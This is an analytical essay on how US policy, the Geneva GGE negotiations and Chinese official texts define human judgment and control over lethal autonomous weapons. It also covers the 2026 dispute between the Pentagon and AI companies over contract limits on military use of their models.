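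The standard thus allows a single human decision to cover several attacks, provided that the decision was informed and the weapon stays within its limits. It doesn't specify how many attacks the decision can cover or for how many hours. This becomes difficult in Tan's example of the scattered tank formation. Tan argues that if the drones went on to hunt for individual tanks, that might break the chain of judgment, and it would be unclear whether the commander is responsible if a drone attacks unlawfully.

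### No banned weapons and no required loop

Directive 3000.09 does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Horowitz and the Congressional Research Service have both corrected the belief that it does, which Horowitz found even inside the Pentagon. A paper the United States presented in Geneva in 2018 describes the directive's wording as "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" whose programming makes "decisions" about targets.

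Senior officials can still refuse to approve a particular weapon, and one that could not comply with the law of war would fail the legal review. This makes the policy a licensing system. A drone that hunts individual soldiers without supervision would have great difficulty getting approved, but the directive does not ban it in advance.

The directive also does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz writes that his office left the phrase out on purpose because it suggests constant supervision, which even ordinary missiles do not have. Officials add to the confusion by using "loop" for different things. A human is always in the loop of a military operation, in the sense that somebody sends the forces and approves the mission, but a human need not choose or confirm the target of each attack.

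Nuclear weapons are the exception. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them or stop using them. Since the department can evidently write such a requirement when it wants one, the absence of one from Directive 3000.09 is more significant.

US policy permits lethal autonomous weapons, but that doesn't show that the military uses them. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed such weapons or is developing them. Tan knows of no report that the military has deployed an offensive weapon of this kind, and of no direct official statement that it hasn't.

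### Whether the standard rules anything out

Critics see "appropriate" as a word that can justify almost any arrangement. Developments Today's *A Deal With Far-Reaching Implications* lists three common complaints: the directive does not specify what is appropriate, does not require a person to approve each target, and lets people approve whole categories of target in advance for semi-autonomous weapons. The first two are correct. The third misreads the directive, under which a weapon that picks its own targets from a category counts as autonomous and normally needs senior approval. But critics can reply that senior officials may approve such a weapon, which would still leave the choice of targets within the category to the machine.

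The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague to settle whether a commander may, for example, order a drone to search a province for a week and destroy any T-72 tank it finds. A critic could object that one order for the whole week involves too little judgment. The commander could answer that the enemy has the only T-72s in the province, that civilians have left, and that jamming makes supervision impossible.

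The surrounding rules constrain the drone more than the requirement for appropriate human judgment does. If the commander intended the search to last one day, the drone must not attack on the third. If testers found that it mistook tractors for tanks, it should fail the requirement to work as expected in realistic conditions. If operators could not understand when it would fire, its controls would be inadequate. A reviewer could reject the drone on any of these grounds without deciding how much judgment is appropriate.

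American officials reply to the critics that a single fixed level of human judgment would produce bad results across such different weapons. A rule that a person must approve every target would prevent a ship from using Phalanx in automatic mode against a salvo of missiles, yet it would allow an operator to approve strikes by reflex. The officials also argue that technology changes quickly, so a detailed international standard could be obsolete soon after states adopt it.

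The other reply is that the phrase was never meant to set limits by itself, because law and internal review also set them. A 2017 US working paper calls the law of war "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. In a later paper (United Nations, 2019), the United States told the GGE that internal testing and legal review are essential to applying that law.

The first reply explains why there is no single level of judgment, but not why the department publishes no levels at all. It could set one level for guns that shoot down missiles over open sea and a stricter one for drones over towns, and revise both as technology changed. The second reply is strongest for the worst weapons, because a drone that could not tell soldiers from civilians would fail a legal review however the department defined "appropriate". The reply is weaker for a weapon that is lawful if used carefully.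 The department decides case by case how much care a commander must take with such a weapon, in reviews that outsiders seldom see.

America's allies use similarly loose wording. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and Britain for "appropriate human oversight". Loose wording is therefore not evidence that the United States is unusually permissive, but it makes it hard to tell from a weapon's approval under one of these standards how closely anyone will supervise it.

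### The 2026 dispute with AI companies

In early 2026 this question became part of a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that Anthropic refused to drop its contract's bans on using the model in lethal autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for "all lawful purposes".

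On 26 February the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or conducting mass domestic surveillance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that current AI was not reliable enough to power robotic weapons without endangering troops and civilians. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

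The courts have since disagreed about that designation. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that it was unlawful retaliation against the company, according to a CNN report quoted on a military blog (CDR Salamander, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the company's blacklisting from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

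The dispute was mainly about who sets the limits on a model once the military has it: the company, the executive, the courts or Congress. But the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" helps explain why existing policy could not settle it. Anthropic's proposed terms required that a human remain in the kill chain, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026). Directive 3000.09 does not require this for each strike, since a commander's earlier order can count as the human judgment. If the Pentagon approved a fully autonomous weapon under the directive, using Claude in it could therefore be a "lawful purpose". Parnell's statement described what the department wanted at the time and did not limit what it could do later.

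OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accepted the Pentagon's wording with conditions. *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes a clause that keeps the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the department's main directive on these weapons requires human *judgment*, which American diplomats spent years explaining is not the same as control. The directive mentions "operator control" over the selection of targets only in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons.

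Read literally, the clause may prohibit very little that the directive allows. OpenAI could argue for a broader reading, in which "human control" covers every human decision the department requires. The contract also bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under the same authorities. OpenAI says it can check for violations with its own monitoring software.

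The contract cites the directive by date, 25 January 2023. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) ask whether the parties thereby fixed the rules as they stood on that day. The date appears in the sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to department policy without a date. A court might therefore let that sentence's meaning change whenever the department rewrites its policy.

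The department already has orders, under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to update the directive. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect "the chain of command" and are "controllable", and it keeps commanders "responsible and accountable" for the lawful use of AI. It does not contain the phrase "human judgment".

In their assessment, Horowitz and Nguyen found more continuity than change in the memorandum and welcomed its stress on accountability. But accountability mostly comes after an attack, whereas judgment comes before it and may prevent a mistake. An update that kept only the language of accountability would lose that safeguard, because a commander can be answerable for a strike that nobody thought about.

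Congress may keep the older phrase regardless of what the Pentagon does. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put it into its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". That is stricter than the directive's main sentence, which requires designers only to make such judgment possible. If the draft were enacted, a future secretary could not drop the requirement without a new law.

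## Meaningful human control and the wording agreed in Geneva

The phrase "meaningful human control", which American diplomats have long resisted, comes from Article 36, a small British campaign group. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that obliges states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. In 2013 it began publishing papers arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with moving human control to the centre of the debate.

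The phrase "meaningful human control" is awkward to oppose. A government can justify rejecting a ban on autonomous weapons by saying it needs them to defend its ships. But to reject meaningful human control, it has to explain which attacks it would leave uncontrolled or dispute the wording, as most objectors in Geneva have done.

The reference to *individual* attacks matters as much as the adjective. If states agreed on where one attack ends and the next begins, a rule based on it would prevent a single approval from covering everything a weapon destroys in a week-long search, a limit the American standard does not set.

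*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) set out for delegates in Geneva the two premises behind the word "meaningful". The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the attack in any substantive sense. Two years later, American diplomats concluded from almost the same example that judgment matters more than control, whereas Roff and Moyes had kept the word "control" and asked what would make it meaningful.

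### Three accounts and one attack

The main accounts of meaningful control lead to different conclusions about the same attack. Suppose an army wants to destroy a mobile rocket launcher that has been firing from a valley. The commander sends a loitering munition that has no data link but carries software that recognises such launchers. It may search a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for up to two hours. A village lies at the northern end of the valley.

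Roff and Moyes propose four conditions:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the place where it will operate.
- A person judges and acts in good time, and could still intervene.
- Somebody is accountable to a certain standard.

The commander in the valley could probably meet most of these four conditions. Tests could show how often the munition mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher, recent photographs could show who is in the valley, and an inquiry could later establish who gave the order. But nobody can intervene once the munition is in the air. The commander could choose a munition with a communications link, or limit the search to ten minutes so that little can change before impact. It is hard to say whether a short search makes up for the lack of a link, because each condition can be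 met to a greater or lesser degree.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published a more abstract account of control with two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*, neither of which depends on anybody holding a switch. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

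The commander has a strong reason not to hit the launcher if it stops beside the village school. A munition that reliably breaks off the attack in such cases tracks that reason, even without a radio, but one that recognises launchers and not schools doesn't. Tracing could fail because nobody understood both the munition and the conditions in which it was used, even if everyone did their job competently. The commander may have received the munition the day before and know little beyond the manual, while the engineers who know its error rate never imagined anyone using it near a village.

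This account explains why a data link does not guarantee control, but it would be difficult to write into a treaty. An inspector can check whether a drone has a radio much more easily than whether it responds to a commander's moral reasons. A sufficiently capable machine might also satisfy the tracking condition with very little human involvement, which is what campaigners hoped to prevent.

The ICRC's delegate told the GGE's final session, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026, that humans have to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but that IHL does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). Controlling the effects means being able to anticipate, direct and limit what the weapon does to people and objects.

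Under the ICRC's approach, the commander could exercise most of the control before launch, by drawing the search area to exclude the village and choosing an hour when the road is empty. The munition might then need no data link. But if refugees were walking through the valley, there might be no safe enough area or time, and the commander would have to use a different weapon. The ICRC would also prohibit the weapons that are hardest to control in this way.

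Control over effects protects the village, but Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that human control must also support accountability and ensure that a moral agent, "and not an artificial one", makes decisions about people's lives. On their view, a flawless strike on the launcher could still be objectionable, because no person decided to kill that particular crew. They think the most important problem is to establish which forms of control belong exclusively to human operators.

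### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The GGE's drafts did not use the campaigners' word "meaningful". Belgium's delegate recalled in September 2026 that many delegations, including Belgium's, had first asked for meaningful human control, and that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise. The 2025 drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair submitted a background paper on the phrase, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Delegations were still debating what the phrase meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

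In the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that such judgement and control "is needed" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The next paragraph listed measures by which states "should" ensure it:

- keeping the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations
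- making sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- preventing the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning as it operates
- making sure that the weapon can be deactivated in time or can disable itself
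- confining the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

This list is closest to the ICRC's account. It would require the commander in the valley to mark out the perimeter, specify launchers as the target, set the two-hour limit and decide how many launchers the munition may hit, but it would not require anyone to watch the munition search.

"Context-appropriate" served much the same purpose as "appropriate" in the American directive, because both let the level of human involvement vary with the weapon and the situation. The draft was more specific about the number of engagements, on which the directive sets no limit, but the word "should" meant the measures were not obligatory.

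### Whether the law already requires it

In 2025, the United States objected to the premise of the chair's background paper that context-appropriate human judgment and control was a settled concept. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the American delegation argued that the term was new and not a requirement under IHL. It added that states understood "human control" and its variants differently, and that combining judgment and control "in a single package" would leave more room for conflicting interpretations. It said the group should instead spell out the core rules of IHL and the specific measures that help implement them. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* says the United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas of this kind.

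At the September 2026 session, Israel's delegate similarly called judgment and control "possible means of supporting compliance" with IHL and denied that they were a separate rule. Australia, which broadly supported the chair's text, took the same view.

Some governments on the other side concede that IHL has no explicit rule on human judgment and control. Denmark's delegate accepted this but maintained that using an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement to comply with existing rules. The ICRC likewise denied that it was proposing a new standard. It argued that control over effects follows from existing rules, which require users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

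Britain and Norway both relied on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which governs precautions in attack. Britain's delegate read the article as requiring people to make judgments about an attack's expected effects and military advantage, which armed forces then apply through "measures of control". Norway's delegate stressed the article's duty of constant care, which can oblige a commander to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

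The United States is right that "meaningful human control" is not a rule of IHL, but neither is its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Even without using either phrase, the law already requires some control, because a commander who cannot tell what a weapon will hit has no basis for judging that the attack is proportionate. The United States came close to accepting this in September, when its delegate described three measures as "always necessary" under the IHL rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians.

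But IHL does not specify how much control is enough, or whether it has to continue after launch. Governments that worried about a new legal standard had some reason for concern. Belgium's delegate said that these paragraphs should do more than restate IHL, because their value lay in explaining how human control works for this type of weapon.

### Why the words changed places

The chair circulated a first draft of the final report on 7 July 2026. The draft called for "human judgment and control" and made clear that this did not necessarily mean constant direct human control. The phrase no longer included "context-appropriate", and a separate paragraph covered context.

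During the final session, the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead, and a second sentence saying that humans exercise this control "directly or indirectly". Israel's delegate argued for the new order on the grounds that "human judgment and control", presented as a single concept, might suggest "a form of ongoing human control over the operation of the system". Israel wanted the wording to allow people to exercise judgment by designing the system, setting its operating limits and deciding whether to activate it, without anyone supervising it throughout.

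The objections were partly about grammar. Readers naturally apply "human" to both nouns in "human judgment and control", but in "control and human judgment" the control might not be human. Pakistan's delegate warned that the new wording might imply that "a machine could control itself", although only people set an area, limit a search or decide on a type of target. Human Rights Watch (2026) also urged the group to attach "human" to both words. Norway's delegate regarded "human judgment and control" as "already a major concession", but feared that technology was gradually reducing the human role and wanted the phrase to counter that.

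Sri Lanka's delegate preferred to put human judgment first so that control would serve a person's moral and legal reasoning. If control came first, it might come to mean technical oversight of a system. Greece also preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercised the control.

The July draft had already dealt with the worry about constant supervision. Norway, Pakistan and China all accepted a sentence ruling out a requirement for it, but preferred the original order. The reversal therefore did something more. Britain's delegate stated this most plainly, saying that control by humans is "only one facet" of all the controls needed to comply with IHL. Another such control is a geographical limit that a person sets and the munition's software enforces.

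There is nothing sinister in that, since armies have long relied on safety catches and fuses. But a government could now point to a well-designed machine as evidence of "control". Only the reference to judgment would require it to show that a *person* was involved. The sentence about human beings exercising control, directly or indirectly, limits that argument, so the paragraph depends on that sentence more than its opening phrase suggests.

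### A decision before launch, and the means to act on it

Under the chair's second sentence, human beings could exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use of the weapon would comply with IHL. Delegations on both sides of the debate objected to the words "provided they determine".

Israel thought the condition too strict, because it might require a human decision about every use. Pakistan and Norway thought it too weak. As Pakistan read it, a commander could satisfy the whole paragraph by deciding in good faith before launch that an attack would be lawful, even with no way to constrain the weapon afterwards. New Zealand also wanted compliance to cover both the decision and what people did after it.

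Ireland proposed alternative wording that would require people, however they exercised control, to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate objected that this seemed to require constant control, which would be impossible in air defence, where a person has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. Finland pointed out that every weapon has "a point of no return" after which nobody can call off the attack, and suggested deleting Ireland's phrase "throughout the operation of the system".

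Under Norway's narrower reading, the person needs to be able to act on a judgment only when the law requires one. For a ship's gun firing at a missile, that may be when the crew switches on automatic mode. In the valley, however, a wedding party could drive into the search area after an hour. The commander may then have a duty to reconsider, but could not act on it without a data link. The commander would therefore have to keep the search so short, or choose an area so empty, that the need to reconsider was unlikely to arise.

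Norway's version answers Singapore's objection and keeps what Ireland wanted. It also shows how much weight Finland's point deserves. An artillery shell passes its point of no return when the gun fires and lands within a minute or two. The munition in the valley has no link, so it also passes that point at launch, but it then searches for a target for up to two hours.

Pakistan's delegate thought the United States was closer to this position than it appeared. The American delegation had proposed that people give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including by measures taken before use. The two governments differed over what "giving effect" involves. If it means acting with care, a diligent commander has done enough regardless of what the weapon can do. Pakistan wanted commanders to have the *capacity* to act, which even a careful commander lacks if the weapon does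 not allow it.

### Requirements or a menu

The measures were as contentious as the phrase. Israel wanted to introduce them with the words "can include, where appropriate". Australia, Canada and Finland also read them as examples whose use depends on the circumstances, but the ICRC considered them a bare minimum. The text set no maximum area or duration, and in places required only that users be able to limit a weapon's effects. Treating even these measures as optional would make them meaningless.

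The chair left open whether the measures were mandatory or optional. Norway's delegate called the introductory line "quite clever" because it did not commit to either. Pakistan preferred a mandatory list but could accept the ambiguity: "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either."

On one point, the United States wanted stronger language than the chair. The draft provided that the people responsible "can" limit the weapon's effects. The American delegate objected that being able to limit effects does not satisfy IHL, and that people need to limit them as far as the rules require. The United States also asked for an explicit assessment of expected civilian deaths, civilian injuries and damage to civilian objects.

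The chair's September text no longer mentioned the number of engagements, on the view that "scale of operation" already covered it. Denmark welcomed the deletion, but Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the reference back. Norway's delegate said that capping engagements, and requiring a human to authorise the weapon again once it reached the cap, was a very practical way to keep its actions in line with the commander's intentions. Without a cap, a munition used in a larger operation could destroy one launcher or forty on the same order. The cap was also the measure closest to Article 36's original demand for control over individual attacks.

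The United States, Israel and China all resisted the measure on mission parameters, which barred a system from substantially changing its parameters unless a human made or authorised the change. The American delegate called it "problematic from both a practical and legal perspective". Israel argued that a system might lawfully update itself within limits that people had set in advance, and proposed to bar only changes that would violate IHL. Belgium thought the measure was too loose because it did not specify which human, so an employee of the manufacturer might approve changes to a weapon in the field. It proposed to require authorisation from "a human operating the system".

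### What China asked for

China's delegate told the session that "human control should be a core element of this provision". The delegate called judgment very important but said it was part of human control over weapons. The delegate spoke mostly in Chinese, so the English wording comes from a speech-recognition transcript of an interpreter. China wanted more emphasis on human responsibility but was willing to support returning to "human judgment and control", as African states, Pakistan and Mexico had proposed.

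China sided with states that wanted stronger wording and opposed the reversal that Israel and Britain favoured. But it also wanted to keep the sentence ruling out constant human control, because battlefields vary, and it proposed weakening most of the measures that would have given the phrase a specific meaning.

China considered the reference to scale of operation, duration and geographical scope "quite limiting" and suggested keeping only the types of target. It called the word "responsible" in "responsible chain of command" a subjective judgment but was prepared to accept it. It also wanted to cut the details of what a human must assess, arguing that legal obligations are "internal affairs" and that states cannot have a uniform standard. On mission parameters, China feared the text would lead to constant human control and exclude authorisation that people had reliably given beforehand.

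The Chinese and American positions cross over:

| Point in the draft | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | Opposed combining judgment and control as one standard | Wanted human control at the core; supported "human judgment and control" |
| Chain of command | Always necessary | Accepted "responsible" reluctantly |
| What people must assess | Wanted expected civilian harm spelled out | Wanted less detail |
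| Limits on area and duration | Kept them, and added the timing and location of an attack | Wanted to delete them |
| Changes to mission parameters | Objected | Objected |

In the valley, China's version would have the commander specify the type of target, but not necessarily an area or a time limit. The American version would have the commander assess the danger to the village and limit it, through the search area or the two-hour limit if necessary. It would not use the term "human control" for any of this. Comparing only the main phrases would therefore make China seem stricter.

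China's position has a reasonable basis. Its delegate argued that distinction and precaution are the real tests of lawful use, and that forces may meet them in different ways in different battles. A short time limit adds little protection, for example, if a weapon patrols empty ocean. But the text listed area and duration as things people could restrict and gave no figures, so an army could have set a very long limit over the ocean and a short one over a town.

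On 3 September, after the chair issued a revised draft, China's delegate said that China had made concessions on key aspects but still had "some concerns which are yet to be responded to", according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). The delegate did not list these concerns and offered to meet other governments halfway. India thought the paragraphs on the human role were in good shape by then but that the list of measures needed more discussion.

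### The text the GGE adopted

Paragraph numbers changed during the last two days, so a number quoted from the debate may not match the adopted report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). For most of the week, paragraph 36 dealt with control and judgment, paragraph 37 with context and paragraph 38 with the measures. On 3 September, the chair deleted an earlier paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons, so these three became paragraphs 35, 36 and 37 (United Nations, 2026). By the next evening, the measures had moved again, to paragraph 36, and Türkiye's delegate referred to the measure on mission parameters as 36(d), according to the United Nations.

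The adopted report kept the reversed order, but its other changes mattered at least as much. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the text for affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But it reports that states narrowed the legal basis from international law in general to international humanitarian law, and removed the references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames certain states, "including Russia and the United States", for weakening provisions that had wide support.

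Some of these qualities remained in the text until nearly the end. On 3 September, Chile's delegate complained that explainability no longer appeared alongside predictability, reliability and traceability. The adopted text includes none of the four, and so omits most of Roff and Moyes's condition about the technology itself. A requirement to control effects may bring some of that condition back indirectly, because a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. Each state would then have to work out for itself how predictable a weapon has to be.

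The removal of design and development from the GGE's text is odd because the main sentence of the American directive is about how engineers design weapons. The United States therefore holds its own engineers to a higher standard on this point than the GGE's text sets for engineers anywhere. Covering designers in the text would also make it easier to satisfy tracing, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, since designers may be the only people who understand how the weapon recognises a target.

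Human Rights Watch presents human control as a requirement of the text, whereas Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that control and human judgment add nothing to existing IHL. The choice of verbs gives some support to Türkiye's reading. Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate listed paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 as places where states had used "must". The list was not exhaustive, but it omitted paragraph 36, which contains the measures, and paragraph 35, which the numbering suggests now contains the sentence on control and human judgment.

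## Controllability and human-machine interaction in Chinese texts

China's delegate to the GGE ranked judgment under human control in September 2026, whereas American diplomats put judgment first. The Chinese ranking reflects three terms that Chinese officials use together: 可控 (controllable), 人类控制 (human control) and 人机交互 (human-machine interaction).

All three ideas appear together in two paragraphs of the 2021 position paper. Xinhua reported that Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, presented the paper as the country's first proposal for regulating military AI.

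### Two paragraphs from 2021

In the first paragraph, on "technological security", China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks countries to keep improving the "security, reliability and manageability" of AI and their own capacity to assess and manage it. The ministry then requires human control of "relevant weapon systems" and efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. Finally, it says countries should keep AI data secure and use it less for military purposes.

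The English paper uses "must" three times, all in this paragraph, and elsewhere mostly uses "need to" or "should" for what countries are to do. Human control is therefore one of the ministry's firmest demands, along with data security. The sentence on human control doesn't specify who has to exercise it or which weapon systems are "relevant".

The ministry's paper groups human control with reliability and data protection, among the things that engineers and administrators look after, rather than with law and ethics. Law and ethics have a separate paragraph, which covers IHL, collateral casualties and misuse.

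Under the second paragraph, on research and development, countries should restrain themselves and "implement necessary human-machine interaction across the entire life cycle of weapons". How much interaction is necessary depends on the combat environment and the weapon, so "necessary" is flexible in much the same way as "appropriate" in the American directive.

Suppose a navy buys a drone to patrol a coast. Designers choose which boats it should treat as hostile, testers record its mistakes, a crew sets the patrol area, and technicians withdraw the software when it gets old. All of them interact with the machine during its life cycle, and none needs to be watching a screen when it fires. The paragraph could require someone to watch if circumstances made that "necessary", but it leaves countries to decide when that is.

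The ministry also wants countries to treat the human as "the final subject of responsibility", set up an accountability mechanism for AI and train operators. This rules out blaming the machine but leaves open whether the programmer, the operator or the general should be held responsible for a particular strike.

### What the translations change

Foreign delegates know these paragraphs mainly in English. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the 2021 paper in English only. When China circulated its next paper, on autonomous weapons, the English text was labelled "Unofficial Translation" (China 2022). A month later the UN issued that paper, also in English only.

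Chinese specialists noticed early that terminology could cause problems. A day after Li submitted the position paper, Zhu (2021) reported in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* on five rounds of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. The experts agreed on most AI terms but clearly differed over the scope of a few. Zhu suggested that the two sides exchange translations of their official papers and work on a shared glossary.

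The experts eventually produced parallel American and Chinese glossaries, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published the Chinese list as *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (Tsinghua CISS, 2024). Two of its fourteen contributors work at the army's National University of Defense Technology. The list doesn't bind the government, but it defines several terms that the official papers leave undefined.

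| Chinese term | Close translation | Official English | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 可控 | able to be controlled | "manageable" or "controllable" | "Manageable" is softer |
| 人类控制 | control by humans | "human control" | Little change |
| 人机交互 | interaction between people and machines | "human-machine interaction" | Little change, though the Chinese is also the name of an engineering field |
| 最终责任主体 | the party that ultimately bears responsibility | "final subject of responsibility" | The English is obscure |
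| 研发操作 | development and operation | "research and development" | The English is narrower |
| 由人主导 | led by people | "human primacy" | The English is more abstract |

The first row causes the most confusion. Chinese officials also use 可控 to describe risks they consider contained, and "manageable" captures that sense well. But Chinese readers see at once that 可控 is related to 控制, the ordinary word for control, because the two share a character. "Manageable" hides that connection, so English readers see separate demands for management and control. The English edition of Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) uses "controllably" in a sentence where the official English of the 2022 paper has "manageable".

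The English heading of the second paragraph, "research and development", loses more of the meaning. When China listed the subjects of its 2021 paper in a later UN submission, it called this one 研发操作, which covers operating weapons as well as developing them. That explains why the paragraph discusses the training of operators. Readers of only the English might conclude that human-machine interaction mainly concerns research and development.

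In November 2023, Defence Ministry spokesman Wu Qian said that weapons should remain 永远处于人类控制之下, "forever under human control" (China's Ministry of National Defense, 2023, *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用*). The 2021 English text requires human control but does not include "forever" or "always". The difference would matter for a munition that people control until launch but not afterwards.

The official English version of the 2022 paper describes acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that "are always under human control", which sounds firmer than the Chinese given by Tsinghua CISS, 应始终, "*should* always be". But the English continues with "It means" and lists secure, credible, reliable and manageable use, suspension at any time, and compliance with IHL, so human control becomes a summary of those qualities. The Tsinghua version introduces them with 且, "and", which makes them requirements in addition to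 human control. Tsinghua CISS may have paraphrased, and one character is thin evidence about what Beijing intended, but the English is the version delegates in Geneva have.

### A controllable weapon and an unexamined attack

The Tsinghua scholars treat "human control" as another name for controllability. By their definition, human judgment should be part of how people develop, deploy and use an AI system, so that they can guide, supervise, assess, suspend or end what it does. The system should also meet ethical, legal and safety standards, and humans should be ultimately responsible for it.

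This fits the ranking that China's delegate gave in September. But the judgment in question is spread over the system's whole life, and the definition would apply to a chatbot or a power station as well as a missile. The definition, which draws partly on a Chinese guide to AI ethics standards, concerns whether people are *able* to direct and stop the system. That depends on the technology and the organisation running it: how predictable the software is, whether the radio link works, and whether the supervisors are competent.

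A hypothetical navy guards a harbour with armed drone boats. The boats performed well in tests, headquarters can halt them, and every action is logged. One night, while the supervisor is handling an alarm on another screen, a boat classifies an unlit launch as hostile and sinks it. The navy could reasonably call its boats controllable, even though nobody considered that attack before it happened.

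The American standard might also allow the attack, since the order that sent the boats out could count as the human judgment. But a reviewer applying that standard would examine the order and what the commander knew when giving it, while a reviewer applying controllability would examine the boats and the people who maintain them. Careful judgment can also be combined with poor control, as when an officer studies a bridge for an hour before deciding to destroy it, then fires a rocket whose guidance fails one time in five.

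Several of the Tsinghua entries on the steps of an attack leave much to the AI system. Once the system has recognised a target, it also verifies the target's identity and confirms that attacking it is lawful under the law of war and the rules of engagement. The United States has told the GGE that a weapon need not make legal assessments. Another Tsinghua entry provides for a review of the AI's decisions through "processes and mechanisms" (过程和机制) but does not require a person to carry it out.

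The same scholars define "meaningful human control" much more strictly. They note that it is not an official military term and explain it as final confirmation by people at critical points, such as verifying the target, locking on and launching the strike. That is close to a human in the loop and more than the ICRC asks for, so a Chinese official who understood the phrase this way would have good reason to avoid it. The glossary's Chinese term, 有目的的人类控制, is also unhelpful because it literally means "purposeful human control".

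The term "human-machine interaction" also does not necessarily imply human control. To a Chinese engineer, 人机交互 is the study of how people and computers exchange information, and the Tsinghua entry mentions speech recognition, gesture recognition and virtual reality. A clear touchscreen is good interaction in this sense, even if its user cannot refuse an attack. Under "intelligent weapons", the scholars add that people should keep the "necessary" ability to intervene when a weapon is highly autonomous, but how much this requires depends on what counts as necessary.

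### From 2016 to 2026

China initially objected that the terms others used were vague. Its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) called for a strict definition of the human role and argued that "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" could not replace such a definition.

In the 2016 paper, China also doubted that the weapons could tell soldiers from civilians and stated that they were "incapable of proportionate decisions". It expected that holding anyone accountable for their use would be difficult. In its view, national weapons reviews would not solve the problem, because they vary from state to state and their findings are not binding.

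China introduced human-machine interaction as a remedy in a second paper, in April 2018. It argued that such interaction helps prevent indiscriminate killing caused by "breakaway from human control", according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018). In its 2021 position paper, China recommended both ideas to all countries.

The biggest change came in a 2022 paper, when China introduced its class of "acceptable" weapons, which are highly autonomous but always under human control. These weapons comply with proportionality, whereas China had said in its 2016 paper that lethal autonomous weapons could not. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, because the 2016 paper had no agreed definition of the weapons and may have been about machines with no human involvement. But the 2022 paper allows for weapons that the 2016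 paper had not mentioned.

A weapon can be both highly autonomous and under constant human control only if control means supervision. In the 2022 paper, autonomy lets weapons depend less on people while they carry out missions "assigned by human beings". People therefore assign the mission and can suspend the weapon, but the weapon may carry out most of the mission itself, possibly including choosing targets.

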